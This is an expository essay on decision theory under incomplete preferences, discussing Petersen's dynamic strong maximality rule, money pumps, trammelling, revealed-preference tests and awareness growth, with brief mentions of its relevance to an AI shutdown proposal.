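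With preferential gaps, switching plans can leave an agent worse off even when its preferences never change. In the souring example, a naive agent that uses strong maximality alone can set out for B and then switch to A− when it plans again.

### An agent that replans at every step

Proposition 2 shows that DSM prevents this drift. Let n be a choice node, n′ a node directly after it, and p a plan available at n that passes through n′. Then p is permissible at n if and only if the rest of p is permissible at n′. Petersen calls this strong dynamic consistency. It means that a plan that is permissible now stays permissible as the agent carries it out, and that the rest of a plan is permissible later only if the whole plan was permissible earlier.

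For transitive preferences, one can prove both halves by comparing each outcome with every outcome available at the start. Let M be the set of maximal outcomes at the start, meaning the available outcomes to which the agent prefers no other available outcome.

An outcome in M stays permissible as long as the agent can reach it. Moving through the tree only removes outcomes. If nothing in the original set was better than x, then none of the remaining outcomes is better, so x satisfies clause (a) of DSM. Nothing the agent has passed up was better either, so x also satisfies clause (b).

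*An outcome outside M never becomes permissible.* If x is not in M, some outcome y with y ≻ x was available at the start. Clause (a) excludes x while y is still available, and clause (b) excludes x once the agent has passed y up.

Under DSM, the permissible outcomes at any node n are the members of M that the agent can still reach. If the agent can reach an outcome from both n and n′, then that outcome is permissible at both nodes or at neither, which is Proposition 2.

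Only the second half depends on clause (b), since maximality alone guarantees the first. Suppose an agent can go left, to a choice between A+ and B−, or right, to a choice between A− and B. As before, B− is a slightly worse version of B, and there is a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

| Node | Available | Permissible by clause (a) alone | Permissible under DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
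| Start | A+, A−, B, B− | A+, B | A+, B |
| Left | A+, B− | A+, B− | A+ |
| Right | A−, B | A−, B | B |

With clause (a) alone, the agent could go left planning to take A+, then replan and take B−, although it could have had B by going right. If it went right, it could end up with A−, although it could have had A+ by going left. DSM requires it to take A+ if it goes left and B if it goes right.

It follows that an agent that chooses naively with DSM can reach all of the strongly maximal outcomes and no others (Corollary 1). The agent's last choice must be permissible, and only strongly maximal outcomes are permissible, so it can't reach any others. It can reach each strongly maximal outcome because a plan to reach it remains permissible at every step.

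The same reasoning shows that an agent that has followed the rule from the start always has a permissible choice. M cannot be empty in a finite tree, because transitivity prevents a sequence of successively better outcomes from returning to an earlier one, so the sequence must end at an outcome with none better.

The "no others" part of the corollary implies opportunism, because every outcome outside M is strictly worse than something the agent could have had. Opportunism also covers forced losses, so Proposition 1 is no longer needed for an agent that follows DSM. The "all" part matters more for the agent's gaps, because it means that this protection rules out no outcome that was acceptable at the start. Kay can still end with either the longest holiday or the painting course, wherever they appear in the tree.

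A naive agent of this kind can also change plans freely. If A+ and B are both still available, it can intend to take A+ at one node and B at the next without harm. It has to remember which options it has passed up, but not which plan it had adopted. If it forgot at the right-hand node that A+ had been available, it would again regard A− as permissible.

The rule has a small gap for agents that make mistakes. Add a third branch to the tree in the table, leading only to A− and B−, and suppose the agent takes it by accident. Since A+ and B were available earlier, clause (b) excludes both remaining outcomes and the rule permits nothing. Proposition 2 still holds, because neither outcome was permissible at the start, but the agent still has to choose one. The obvious repair is to ignore clause (b) whenever it excludes every remaining outcome, which would allow the agent to take either. This does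 not affect Corollary 1, since an agent that follows the rule never enters the third branch.

The argument also works for preferences that are Suzumura consistent but not transitive, provided that M is the set of strongly maximal outcomes and clause (b) excludes everything the elimination procedure removed earlier. If a series of comparisons eliminates x from a set, the same comparisons are available in any superset and eliminate x there too. So an outcome that survives at the start also survives later, and clause (b) excludes the rest.

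Petersen calls the result unsurprising under certainty, and the proof supports this, since the agent is in effect choosing from a fixed list. His notion of certainty excludes one unusual case, a sequential version of Newcomb's problem in which a perfect predictor has arranged the outcomes in advance to match what it expects the agent to choose, so the list depends on the choice.

### Backward induction and the problem of ties

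A sophisticated agent works backward from the last choices, and it can't continue when its preferences don't settle one of them. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a way around this in 1995, and the economist Geir Asheim used a similar one for games in 1997. At each tie, the agent splits the problem into several, one for each way of resolving it. The agent solves each problem, compares the solutions, and picks its favourite.

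In the sweetening example, where the agent can take A or go on to a choice between A+ and B, the procedure runs as follows:

1. At the second node A+ and B tie, so the agent considers two versions of the problem.
2. If it would take A+ at the second node, the first node offers A or A+, and it goes on.
3. If it would take B, the first node offers A or B. These tie as well, so both A and B are possible solutions.
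4. Comparing A+, A and B, the agent discards A because it prefers A+. It may aim for A+ or B.

The rule also avoids the money pump in the souring example. If the agent would take A− at the second node, it stops at A. If it would take B, it may stop at A or go on. The solutions are therefore A and B, but not A−. A cautious agent would have to stop at A because it treats its own later choice as a risk, while an agent that splits the problem may go on because it treats that choice as one it can settle in advance.

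This works only if the agent keeps to its plan. Rabinowicz's agents continue with a plan unless they have "a positive reason for deviation", and a gap between A− and B is not such a reason. If the agent solved the rest of the tree afresh at every node, ignoring its plan and past options, it could end with A−. Keeping to the plan prevents this, as clause (b) does for a naive agent.

Even agents that keep to their plans are not always safe from money pumps. By Proposition 4, sophisticated choice with splitting and strong maximality does not guarantee opportunism for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences. The example of a second teacher with a prize to give proves this. She compares ranges of scores as the first teacher does, but leaves two students unranked if each is clearly better in one subject.

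| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | 80–90 | 55–64 |
| Frank | 65–75 | 60–70 |
| Grace | 50–60 | 66–75 |

She prefers Eve to Frank, because Eve is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. She prefers Frank to Grace for the same reason. But Grace is clearly better than Eve at English, so she has a preferential gap between Eve and Grace. She does not like Grace at least as much as Eve, so her preferences don't form a cycle and are Suzumura consistent.

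Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Grace at once or go on and choose between Eve and Frank. Working backward, she sees that she would choose Eve at the second stage. The first stage is then a choice between Grace and Eve, whom she cannot rank, so she may give the prize to Grace, even though she could have given it to Frank, whom she prefers to Grace. Splitting doesn't help, because Frank dropped out one step earlier and the only solutions left to compare are Grace and Eve.

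She cannot justify settling for someone worse than Frank by saying that she would not have chosen him at the second stage. She would have passed him over only because Eve was better still, and that is no reason to accept someone worse than him.

Petersen traces the failure to backward induction's local comparisons and to strong maximality's violation of a condition called Set Expansion. The condition requires that if two options are both permissible in one set, then in any larger set containing it, either both are permissible or neither is. An agent that picks its best options under complete and transitive preferences satisfies this condition, because options tied for best are equally good and anything better than one is better than the other, so local comparisons are harmless. The teacher's choices violate the condition because Eve and Grace are both permissible when they are the only candidates,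 but adding Frank rules out Grace and not Eve.

Set Expansion fails for Kay too. Offered A and B, she may take either, and adding A+ rules out only A. But her preferences are transitive, which is enough to save the splitting procedure as long as she keeps to the plan it selects. An outcome that is maximal at the start never loses a local comparison, so it is always among the solutions she compares at the end. If an outcome y that is not maximal also gets that far, there is something she prefers to y, perhaps something she prefers to that, and so on up to a maximal outcome. By transitivity she prefers that maximal outcome to y, so the final comparison removes y. This argument fails for the teacher, who prefers Frank to Grace and Eve to Frank, but not Eve to Grace.

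So the failure in Proposition 4 requires intransitive preferences, at least for an agent that compares all its solutions at the end and then sticks to its plan. In the abstract of a February 2024 talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps* (Oxford Talks), Petersen reports a similar result, that ordinary maximality combined with backward induction does not guarantee dynamic consistency even when preferences are acyclic. The teacher's preferences are acyclic, and ordinary maximality would have let her give the prize to Grace as well.

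### How the rule repairs backward induction

By Proposition 5, backward induction with splitting reaches a strongly maximal outcome if the agent uses DSM at each node, even when its preferences are not transitive. The agent must apply clause (a) to all the plans available at a node, including those that backward induction has already discarded. At the first stage, the teacher therefore compares Grace with Frank as well as with Eve. Frank eliminates Grace and Eve eliminates Frank, so the teacher must go on and give the prize to Eve.

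At later nodes, clause (b) adds comparisons with outcomes the agent has passed up. Together, the clauses ensure that the agent judges every outcome against the whole tree at every node. When the agent works backward, at each final choice it therefore keeps exactly those outcomes that are strongly maximal in the whole tree, and it drops any branch that contains none. It returns to the first node with all the strongly maximal outcomes, and none of these can eliminate another, because each has already survived comparison with every other outcome in the tree.

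Under certainty, backward induction contributes little to this procedure. An agent that compares everything with everything might as well select an outcome at the start and head for it, and Proposition 5 implies nothing about outcomes that Corollary 1 doesn't already imply. Backward induction only becomes useful once the tree contains chance events.

The argument is simplest for resolute choice. A resolute agent picks a strongly maximal plan at the start and carries it out, so it never ends with an outcome that it would have rejected at the start. Petersen therefore omits the formal derivation. The agent also doesn't need clause (b), because it never reconsiders its plan.

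Gustafsson devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to the case against resolute choice. Resolute choice can require an agent to act against its later preferences, as Kay does when she leaves the party. The rule does not require this of an agent whose preferences stay fixed. If nothing available at the start was better than the agent's chosen outcome, nothing available later is better either. At worst, the agent has to pass up something that it cannot rank against that outcome.

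### Why it matters how much the rule permits

An agent with transitive preferences can easily avoid money pumps by picking one completion of its preferences before its first choice and then maximising that. For example, it might rank B below every version of A, and so take A in the souring example and A+ in the sweetening example. A completion preserves all the agent's strict preferences, so its top outcome is always maximal by the original preferences too. But an agent that ranked B this way would never take B when any version of A was available, and its gap between A and B would no longer affect its choices.

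DSM is distinctive because, when preferences are transitive, no opportunistic rule leaves more outcomes within reach. An opportunistic rule cannot let the agent end with an outcome outside M, because the agent could have had something strictly better, and DSM lets the agent reach every outcome in M.

The same holds if we require dynamic consistency instead. A rule that permits only maximal plans at the start and satisfies both halves of Proposition 2 can later permit only what it already permitted at the start, so it cannot permit anything that DSM forbids.

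This is the question behind Petersen's later article on PhilPeople, which characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for incomplete but transitive preferences. If such a rule starts from maximal plans, it would have to allow the same outcomes as DSM to meet the forum article's standard of consistency.

Without transitivity, DSM is stricter than opportunism requires. It forbids the first teacher to give the prize to Carol when Ann and Bob are also candidates, although she doesn't strictly prefer anyone to Carol. A more lenient rule would keep every outcome that is maximal at the start, even if it isn't strongly maximal, and exclude the rest at all later nodes. This rule would let her choose Ann or Carol and would still be opportunistic. But she would then treat Bob and Carol differently despite being indifferent between them, which Bradley's principle forbids.

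## What counts as completing a preference

An agent that follows dynamic strong maximality (DSM) through a known decision tree can still reach every outcome that was maximal at the start. But at the second node of the souring example, it must choose B even though it has no preference between B and A−. Whether DSM has completed the agent's preferences between these two options depends on what counts as completing a preference.

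Petersen uses more than one standard. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states the Trammelling Concern as a worry about how the agent behaves. In the discussion under the article, Petersen defines trammelling as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. His critics sometimes mean something else again. It helps to separate three tests:

- the outcome test: does choosing in sequence rule out a final outcome that the agent could have picked from a single list of everything in the tree?
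- the node test: is there a node at which the agent must take one of two options that it does not rank?
- the ranking test: could an agent with one complete and transitive ranking make the same choices?

A "yes" to any of these is a sense in which the agent has completed its preferences.

### Outcomes and nodes

In the souring example, an agent picking from a single list of A, A− and B could take A or B. It can also reach either one in the tree, so by the outcome test it has completed nothing. Going on makes A unavailable, but it would do so for an agent with complete preferences too. By the node test, however, the agent has closed a gap, because after going on it must take B over A−.

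In the sweetening example, the agent chooses between stopping at A and going on to a choice between A+ and B. It may end with A+ or B, just as it could if it chose from a single list, so by the outcome test there is again no completion. But the agent must go on, even if it plans to take B and would be giving up A for an option it does not rank against A. If going on led only to B, it would be allowed to stop at A.

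A single choice can have the same effect. When Kay can choose among all three options at once, she may take the painting course (B) but not the six-day holiday (A). Nobody would conclude that she prefers the course to that holiday, since the seven-day holiday (A+) explains why she can't take the shorter one. In the sweetening example, the same explanation applies across two nodes. The souring example is more puzzling because the option that rules out A− is no longer available. An observer who arrives late sees only that the agent can choose between A− and B and never takes A−.

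The node test also depends on how the tree groups the outcomes. The earlier tree has A+ and B− on the left and A− and B on the right. If the agent goes left, it must take A+, and if it goes right, it must take B. If the tree instead has A+ and B on the left and A− and B− on the right, the agent must go left but may then take either outcome. In both trees, the agent may end up with only A+ or B.

This supports the outcome test if the agent's preferences are over outcomes and nothing else matters. Anyone who cares what the agent does on the way to an outcome has a reason to keep the node test. Critics of the shutdown proposal object to this kind of forced move.

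### The argument that a known tree closes no gaps

Petersen and Eric Chen start from Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory, and the choices the agent actually makes. They say that an agent that does not rank A and B can take A once without having to take A over B from then on, and that it is unclear what such a requirement would mean within a known tree. If the agent can later swap A for B, and perhaps swap back, those swaps are part of the tree. Every plan then ends in A or B. Both are permissible, and the rule restricts only where the agent ends up, so every plan is permissible.

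The souring example is harder for them because the agent's path seems to reveal a preference. They grant that once the agent has gone on, its path fits only one completion, so we can use that completion to predict what it will do next. (Strictly, two completions fit: the one with B above A and the one with B level with A.) But they don't think this is a problem. Anyone who knew the tree could have predicted before the agent set off that it would not take A−, so going on has not deprived it of an outcome it was free to choose.

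They illustrate the point with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, an onlooker can predict where it will end up. But the mule is carrying out a plan it picked arbitrarily, so if it walks to the water, that does not mean it has come to prefer the water.

The mule illustrates the difference between predicting a choice and finding a preference behind it, but it doesn't quite match the souring example. DSM would let the mule turn round halfway to the water and eat the hay, because it can still reach both and has passed up nothing better. To match the souring example, someone would have to put a smaller bale next to the bucket and block the way back to the large one. DSM would then require the mule to drink because the small bale was never acceptable while the large one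 was available, so free choice would not explain its drinking.

The argument claims both that picking one of several permissible plans does not create a preference and that the sequence does not rule out an outcome that was impermissible from the start. Given the theorem on reachable outcomes, these claims settle whether dynamic strong maximality completes the agent's preferences under certainty, if the outcome test is the right one. Petersen warns that sceptical readers may not accept this part of the article. Under certainty, only the choice of test is open to doubt, and no theorem about outcomes can settle it.

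### Whether the completion happens at the first moment

John Wentworth thought the argument removed the problem only by definition. On his reading of the rule, the agent somehow picks one permissible plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Petersen and Chen deny that this is trammelling, since several plans were permissible before the agent picked one.

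Wentworth compares this with an agent whose preferences gradually become complete in a direction that nobody can foresee. That would plainly be trammelling, even though the direction was unforeseeable. He therefore concludes that the argument moves all the completion to the first moment. He also doubts that the difference between what an agent must do and what it actually does matters for controlling an AI.

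Petersen replied that nothing is completed at the first moment either. If we treat the whole tree as one choice among A+, A and B, the agent may pick B. That doesn't show that it prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ if offered the same three options again. A+ and B were the permissible options before the agent picked, and they still are afterwards.

Petersen cares about what was permissible beforehand because it shows which outcomes the agent does not mind picking between. It can also distinguish a gap from indifference. If improving one permissible outcome leaves the same outcomes permissible, the agent has a gap between them. Petersen thinks the shutdown proposal needs this lack of preference when the agent is deciding what to do, and he agrees with Wentworth that the proposal needs further conditions to control what the agent then does.

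Wentworth's comparison overlooks a difference between plans and preferences. If Kay came to prefer the painting course to any of the holidays, the preference would affect every later choice between them, whereas a plan to take the course this summer affects only this summer. Next year, if she faces the choice afresh and not as part of the same tree, she can go to the beach. The comparison is much more apt for an agent that never faces a fresh choice because it draws up one plan at the start for everything it will ever do. Such an agent could have followed the other permissible plans but never will, and its gaps no longer make any difference to its actual life.

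Even then, the gaps matter to anyone who has to predict the agent's behaviour before it picks a plan, or who will run many copies of it. Wentworth's objection is strongest for someone dealing with a single agent that has already chosen a plan.

He later asked whether an agent following DSM would still have gaps in its revealed preferences, meaning the preferences one can infer from its behaviour. Petersen pointed out that behaviour can show that there is a gap, show that there is none, or show neither, as when an agent makes a single choice of A with B also available.

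### Can one complete ranking do the same work?

A single set of options is never enough to prove that an agent with transitive preferences has a gap. From A+, A and B, Kay may choose A+ or B but not A. A complete ranking with A+ and B tied at the top and A below them permits exactly the same choices. Any finite set of options has such a ranking, with all the maximal options tied at the top and everything else below. Since an agent in a known tree is in effect choosing from a fixed list of outcomes, a complete ranking can always match the outcomes it may reach in any one such tree.

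This is why Petersen's check uses a second menu of A+, B and the sweetened B+, as well as the first menu of A+, A and B. A ranking that places A+ and B equal wrongly predicts that the agent will always take B+ from the second menu. Every other complete ranking fails on the first menu, because a complete ranking permits both A+ and B there only if it ranks them equally. The incomplete preferences correctly predict the agent's choices from both menus.

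Even one choice from each menu can be enough to rule out a complete ranking, if the observer already knows that the agent prefers B+ to B. Suppose the agent takes B from the first menu and A+ from the second. A complete ranking would then have to put B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+, which contradicts the preference for B+ over B. If the agent took A+ both times, its choices would fit a complete ranking with A+ at the top. An agent that tosses a fair coin between its two permissible options in each menu will choose B and then A+ only a quarter of the time.

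Only some gaps lead to such a contradiction. Those that do occur when an agent prefers one option to another but ranks neither against a third, as Kay does with A+, A and B. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this pattern strong incompleteness.

A complete ranking can still come close to matching the choices of an incomplete one. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) looked for the complete ranking whose choices differ least in total from those of a given incomplete ranking. They proved that the closest ranking is always a completion, so there are only five candidates for Kay's preferences over A+, A and B. A simple way to measure the difference is to count, across all menus, the options that Kay's preferences permit and the ranking rules out, or the reverse. All five rankings match her preferences on the menu of A+ and A.

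| Place of B in the ranking | Menu A+, B | Menu A, B | Menu A+, A, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above A+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Level with A+ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between A+ and A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Level with A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Below A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The best candidate ranks B equal to A+, and its only error is implying that Kay would never choose A when the options are A and B. Someone who never saw her choose between those two could easily think her preferences were complete.

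So the result of the ranking test depends on how much behaviour one looks at. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* concludes that the behaviour DSM produces cannot be represented as that of an agent that has implicitly completed its preferences. This is true of everything DSM permits across different sets of options, but not of behaviour in a single tree. DSM also does not guarantee that an agent will use the freedom it allows. An agent that always broke ties in favour of the A options would follow DSM, and a complete ranking would fit everything it did.

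### Outcomes that combine several choices

A commenter on the article later took up this difficulty, asking what it meant for the agent to face one menu and "next" another. If the second menu lets the agent replace what it took from the first, only the final outcome counts. An agent that takes B and later swaps it for A+ has reached A+ indirectly, which an agent with complete preferences might also do. Petersen answered that "next" need not refer to time. The two menus could be separate problems, and the aim is to find preferences that predict the agent's choice in any such problem.

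He then gave an example in which the choices do come one after the other. The agent first takes A or B+. Then, in addition, it takes A+ or B, and it keeps both items. Kay might choose holidays and courses for two successive summers like this. The tree has four outcomes:

- A and A+
- A and B
- B+ and A+
- B+ and B

Petersen builds preferences over the pairs from preferences over single items. Improving one item and keeping the other makes the pair better, and replacing one item with another that is unranked against it leaves a gap between the two pairs. Three of the four pairs are then maximal. The fourth, A with B, is worse than A+ with B+ if the order of the items doesn't matter.

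Now suppose an observer treats the agent as indifferent between A and B+. Since B+ is better than B, A must be better than B, and A+ must be better still. The observer would conclude that B+ with A+ is better than B+ with B, and wrongly rule out the latter pair.

No other complete ranking of the items works either. The pairs A with A+ and B+ with A+ differ only in A and B+, so if both pairs are permissible, A and B+ must be ranked equally. The pairs B+ with A+ and B+ with B differ only in A+ and B, so these must be ranked equally too. But then A+ is above A, which is equal to B+, which is above B, which is equal to A+, so A+ would be above itself.

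This shows a gap within a single tree, but only if we assume that the agent ranks pairs by ranking the items in them. Without that assumption, we can rank the three permissible pairs equally at the top, and a complete ranking again fits the tree. The assumption is reasonable, because a ranking of pairs that has no connection with the items would not help us predict what the agent will do when one of the items appears in a different pair.

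The commenter accepted that incomplete preferences give better predictions here, but questioned their use in building an agent. If one can always explain a decision afterwards as the choice of an agent with complete preferences, the commenter asked, why not build that agent instead? This is a fair question for a designer who cares about one decision. But the ranking that explains the decision depends on what the agent happened to choose, with A+ at the top if it ended with A+ and B at the top if it ended with B. A designer who builds in either ranking from the start rules out the other outcome. That is a loss only if the designer wants both to remain possible in new situations, as Elliott Thornley does for different shutdown times.

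### What an observer would have to see

Some critics hold that only outward behaviour matters. They argue that an agent that avoids money pumps by remembering what it has turned down settles its preferences as it chooses, and that to an outsider it looks just like an agent that had complete preferences all along.

In a single history through a known decision tree, an agent with transitive preferences that follows dynamic strong maximality (DSM) never shows a violation of completeness, however many choices it makes. Suppose the agent ends with outcome X. It preferred no outcome available at the start to X, so its preferences can be completed in a way that ranks X at the top of those outcomes, tied only with any it finds exactly as good. An agent that maximised this complete ranking could have taken the same path.

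Thornley has proposed a sequence of offers that seems to show one. An observer who knows that the agent prefers A with an extra dollar to A alone proceeds as follows:

1. Offer A or B. The agent takes A.
2. Offer to swap A for B. The agent accepts, so it seems to prefer neither to the other.
3. Offer to swap B for A with the extra dollar. The agent refuses.

If the agent had been indifferent between A and B, it would have accepted the dollar, so it seems to have a gap. The inference is sound if each offer comes as a surprise, or if the agent considers only the choice in front of it. But if the agent knew about all three offers, an observer can't infer how it compares A with B from the fact that it took A first. It may have wanted B from the start and taken an indirect route to it, in which case a complete ranking with B at the top explains the whole sequence.

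Thornley also gave the condition under which his policy of remembering past options would make an agent's preferences complete in practice. For every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent must have turned down something better than one of the two. Under certainty, an agent following DSM never meets this condition for two maximal outcomes with a gap between them, because the tree contains nothing better than either. Once the agent has turned down A, it can no longer choose A− over B, but the gap between A+ and B remains, as in the sweetening example.

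An observer therefore needs more than one history to see the gap, and the histories must start from different sets of options, though two can be enough. Suppose the observer knows that the agent prefers A to A−. In one trial, the agent has only A− and B as options and takes A−. In a separate trial, it faces the souring example, goes on and takes B. A complete ranking would have to place A− at least as high as B, because of the first trial, and B at least as high as A, because of the second. A− would then be at least as high as A, which the observer knows is false, so an agent with complete preferences could not have made both choices.

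These trials come close to a test that economists have proposed. Mandler (2009) argues in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* that a one-shot choice can't distinguish indifference from incompleteness, but sequences of trades can. Trading never leads an agent to a worse outcome if it is indifferent between the options, but may if they are unranked. Mandler's *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025) uses this to define two options as indifferent if trading one for the other can't make a harmless sequence of trades harmful. In the souring example, swapping B for A− is harmless on its own but harmful after swapping A for B, so A and B are not indifferent.

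An agent following DSM never completes the harmful sequence, so an observer will never see the loss. The observer can instead look for whether the agent sometimes accepts A− for B when it began with B, but never when it gave up A to get B.

Repeated one-shot choices from several menus can also reveal a gap. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued against the common belief in economics that the preferences revealed by an agent's choices must be complete. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give a pattern of choice frequencies that fits Kay exactly. She takes B half the time when the alternative is A+ and half the time when it is A, but she always takes A+ over A. From all three she takes A+ and B equally often. A person who randomised only between equally good options would have to find B as good as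 both A+ and A, and still prefer A+ to A, which a complete ranking rules out because its indifference has to be transitive.

Such frequencies can be hard to interpret. In another of their examples, somebody takes one option over another 99 per cent of the time. This is formally compatible with indifference, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers the first option and sometimes makes a mistake or has a change of mood. Similarly, if Kay took A over B only once in a hundred trials, that would be weak evidence that she has a gap between them.

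An observer might save many trials by asking for every acceptable option at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Participants were then paid based on one menu drawn at random. Those who had chosen only some of its items now picked a single item, and received less cash if it was not among their earlier choices. Those who had chosen every item received one at random. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to maximising a complete ranking, and 83 per cent of these participants had at least one indifference in their ranking.

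Gerasimou's analysis assumed complete preferences, so it was not designed to find gaps. But an agent that chose A+ and B from Petersen's first menu, and A+ and B+ from his second, would reveal a gap in two answers, when doing so might otherwise take many repetitions.

Observers who cannot choose the menus have a much harder task. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that, without completeness, checking whether choices fit the theory becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. Someone who can restart an agent and decide what to offer it avoids much of this difficulty, provided that each trial starts fresh. If the agent still counts what it turned down in an earlier trial, an option it gave up then may rule out A− in the next one, and the gap will seem to have closed.

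## When the tree grows: which gaps are guaranteed to stay open

In a known tree, the agent compares all its plans before its first move. Petersen and Chen's argument that dynamic strong maximality (DSM) closes no gaps depends on this, because anything DSM forbids later was already unacceptable in that first comparison. An agent cannot have compared plans for a choice it had never thought of. For this case, Petersen proves theorems about which choices stay open, but they guarantee much less than the argument for known trees.

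Suppose Kay thinks she has only two options for the summer, the six-day beach holiday and the painting course. She signs up for the course, and the organisers then tell her she can exchange her place for a five-day holiday. She had thought the course was an end point of the tree, but it was a node with a further choice. Petersen calls this kind of discovery awareness growth. His agents assume the tree they see is complete, and discover further choices only when they reach an apparent end point. The theorems cover trees in which the agent makes every move. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* leaves the combination of unawareness and chance for later work.

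### Why a surprise is not a chance event

Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and shows how the two differ in behaviour. An event is null for a person if she does not care what she would receive if it happened. Someone certain that it will stay dry treats rain as null, but she does care what she will receive if it stays dry. For someone unaware of an event, both the event and its negation are null. This is why it is a mistake to treat a surprise as a chance event that the agent thought very unlikely.

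Suppose someone buying a firm has not read the small print of the sale agreement, which mentions a liability she has never thought of. She would pay nothing for a contract that pays out if the liability exists, or for one that pays out if it does not. In Schipper's model, she also cannot know that she is unaware of this particular liability, so she cannot plan for it.

Petersen's definition is looser. His agent "places no credence on" the possibility that an end point is really a choice, which could mean that it gives this possibility zero probability or has never conceived of it. The difference does not affect his theorems, because in both cases the plans the agent compares leave out that choice.

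People sometimes expect a surprise without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is the best way to understand what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls transformative decisions, in which a person expects an option to change her life in ways she cannot yet imagine. She might keep her options open because she expects a surprise. Petersen's agents do not expect surprises, so they do not have this reason to keep their options open.

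His Example 3 compares a chance event with awareness growth. In both versions the agent prefers A to A−, has a gap between B and both A and A−, passes up A, and then has to choose between A− and B.

In the chance version, the agent knows that going on will trigger a chance event that may bring it to the choice between A− and B. Suppose it otherwise gets A. A plan to go on and take A− if the choice comes up then leads to A or A−, which is worse than stopping at A. The agent can therefore rule this plan out before it sets off. If the choice comes up, it takes B for a reason it already had at the start, and Petersen sees no trammelling in this.

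The other result of the chance event matters because, if it were B, the plan would be a gamble between B and A−. The agent might not prefer A to that gamble, since B could rank far above A in some completions of its preferences.

In the unawareness version, the agent at first sees only A and B. It goes for B and then discovers that it can have B or A−. It has compared A with B and B with A−, but has never chosen among all three. Petersen treats these as two separate decision problems, and in each one, taken alone, the agent may choose either option. If the agent nevertheless always takes B in the second problem, to avoid ending up with something worse than A, Petersen grants that one could call this trammelling.

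In both versions the agent passes up A and then takes B over A−, so an onlooker would see no difference. The node test checks whether the agent must take one of two unranked options, and by that test the gap closes both times. Petersen's verdicts differ only because the agent knew different things when it set out.

### When no new outcomes appear

Some gaps stay open if awareness growth only reveals new routes to outcomes the agent already knew about. Suppose the agent sees from the start that it can have A, A− or B, and chooses A. On reaching A, it finds that it can keep A or go on to a choice between A− and B. The tree is larger, but its outcomes are the same, and the agent may still end with A or B. Example 4 follows this pattern.

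By Proposition 7, if a tree without chance events grows but gains no new outcomes, the choice among the initially permissible outcomes that are still available stays open. To prove this, let X be the set of outcomes available at the start and X′ the set available after the tree grows, so that X′ is a subset of X. By Set Contraction, losing other options cannot make an outcome impermissible. Any outcome that was strongly maximal in X and is still available is therefore strongly maximal in X′ too, so the agent may choose it.

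The proposition doesn't cover outcomes that were not permissible at the start. Suppose the agent had instead gone for B and then found a choice between B and A−. Both are strongly maximal in the new tree, so if the agent applied DSM to that tree alone, it could take A−, even though it had known it could have A. To avoid this loss, it has to remember the old tree even when the tree grows without adding new outcomes.

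### When new outcomes appear

If the discovery does bring new outcomes, an agent may regret its earlier choice whether or not its preferences are complete. Suppose it believes that stopping gives A and that going on leads only to B. It stops at A, then learns that going on would have offered A+ as well. A footnote in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* attributes this loss to unawareness, because an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A and B could have made the same choice with the same regret.

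Example 5 is a case in which complete preferences do seem to help. The second teacher with a prize to give has preferences of the right form, since she prefers Eve to Frank and Frank to Grace but has a gap between Eve and Grace. She thinks Eve and Grace are the only candidates, so she may choose either, and she picks Grace. Then she learns that she can switch to Frank, but no longer to Eve.

Whatever she does now, she will end up with a student who is worse than another she could have chosen. She passed up Eve, who is better than Frank, and Frank is better than Grace. If her preferences had been complete and transitive, she would have ranked Eve above Grace and would never have gone for Grace.

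The article gives two conditions for a failure of opportunism under awareness growth: the agent misses every strongly maximal outcome of the combined tree, and one is available after the growth. On a strict reading of the second condition, the teacher does not fail, because Eve is no longer available to her. But Petersen counts her kind of case as a failure in a footnote, because the growth brought nothing better than what was there before. The condition that fits both this case and the agent that missed A+ is that the growth adds no new strongly maximal outcome. That agent is excused because A+ was new, but the teacher could have chosen Eve from the start.

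Transitivity prevents this failure, even without completeness. If the teacher's preferences were transitive, she would prefer Eve to Grace and would not have picked Grace. Petersen therefore assumes transitive preferences from this point on.

He then turns to Example 6, in which the preferences are transitive and a gap still closes. Kay's story has the same structure:

1. She sees a choice between A, the six-day holiday, and B, the painting course. She has a gap between them, so she may take either, and she picks the course.
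2. She discovers that she can exchange the course for A−, the five-day holiday. She has a gap between these too.
3. If she makes the exchange, she ends with five days at the beach when she could have had six. To avoid this, she has to keep the course.

The course is now mandatory, even though she does not prefer it to the five-day holiday.

### The extended rule

Petersen extends DSM to such cases with a rule he calls Global-DSM. To apply it, take the tree that the agent first saw and replace the end point it reached with the choices it has discovered there. The result is the grand tree. An outcome x is permissible after the discovery if and only if:

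- (i) x is strongly maximal among the outcomes now available; and
- (ii) no outcome in the grand tree was more choiceworthy than x, judged from the grand tree's first node.

With transitive preferences, clause (ii) means that the agent prefers nothing in the grand tree to x. In Kay's case, B and A− both satisfy clause (i). The grand tree contains A, A− and B, and she prefers A to A−, so clause (ii) excludes A−. She prefers nothing in the grand tree to B, so B is her only permissible choice.

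The grand tree leaves out discoveries about end points that the agent did not go to. Suppose Kay learns, after choosing the course, that guests on the six-day holiday could have exchanged it for a better painting course. If the tree included this exchange, it would rule out the course she has. The six-day holiday already rules out the five-day one, so she would have no permissible option left. Petersen omits such branches because the agent can't reach them and because including them would make the rule undefined in some cases. The rule forbids only options that are worse than something the agent knew it could have.

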